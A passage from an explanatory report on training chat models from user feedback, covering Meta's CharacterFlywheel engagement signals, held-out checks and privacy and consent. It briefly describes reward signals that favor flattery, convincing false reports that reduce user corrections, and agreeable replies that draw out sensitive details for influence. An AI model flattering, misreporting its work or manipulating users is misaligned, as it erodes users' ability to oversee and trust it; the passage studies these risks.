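A company can also reserve some signals for checking the model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a model for chat characters on its apps. The team decided predictions of users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct training reward. For example, users often don't give a thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question but do give one at the end of a conversation, so the reward would favor long answers and flattery.

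Meta still used two of these signals, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation, to help choose training examples. That is a weaker form of training on the signals, so they weren't completely independent checks.

The twelfth version shows why a second measure is useful. A model of people's preferences based on real users' conversations favored this version over the previous one 70.7% of the time, but a similar model based on internal conversations favored it only 43.7% of the time. Active users also engaged with the characters 2.9% less. Meta now treats disagreement between the two models as a warning. The next three versions did better, but Meta had made other changes too, so it's unclear whether this rule was the reason.

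Meta was trying to increase engagement, so these results provide little evidence about whether the characters were honest. Keeping one signal out of training to use as a check gives little protection if that signal depends on the same user noticing the same error. A convincing false report can lead users to make fewer corrections, add fewer rules and withdraw fewer tasks, all at the same time. An independent test of the finished work is a better check, as long as the company doesn't repeatedly adjust the model until it passes.

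### Privacy and consent

The messages most useful for training can also be the most private. A developer who explains what an agent got wrong may paste in passwords or unreleased code, and someone seeking advice may describe a family conflict. Meta's system for chat characters removes identifying information before conversations reach annotators or training, but a conversation can identify a person even without their name.

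Training for approval could make this worse. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) suggests that agreeable replies may encourage users to return and reveal increasingly sensitive details, which a system could then use to influence them. The paper presents this as a possibility to test, and no study has yet shown the whole sequence.

Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and rules on how companies use data on user behavior. A single checkbox isn't enough to get consent from everyone whose information is shared. For example, a lawyer who agrees to share their chats can't agree on behalf of a client whose case they discuss. Asking for consent also changes the data, since people who do sensitive work are more likely to refuse, and the model then learns less from them.

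Users who refuse to contribute data are still affected by what the model learns from everyone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer a model toward harmful behavior. A company that trains one shared model therefore has to protect both the users who contribute data and those who don't.
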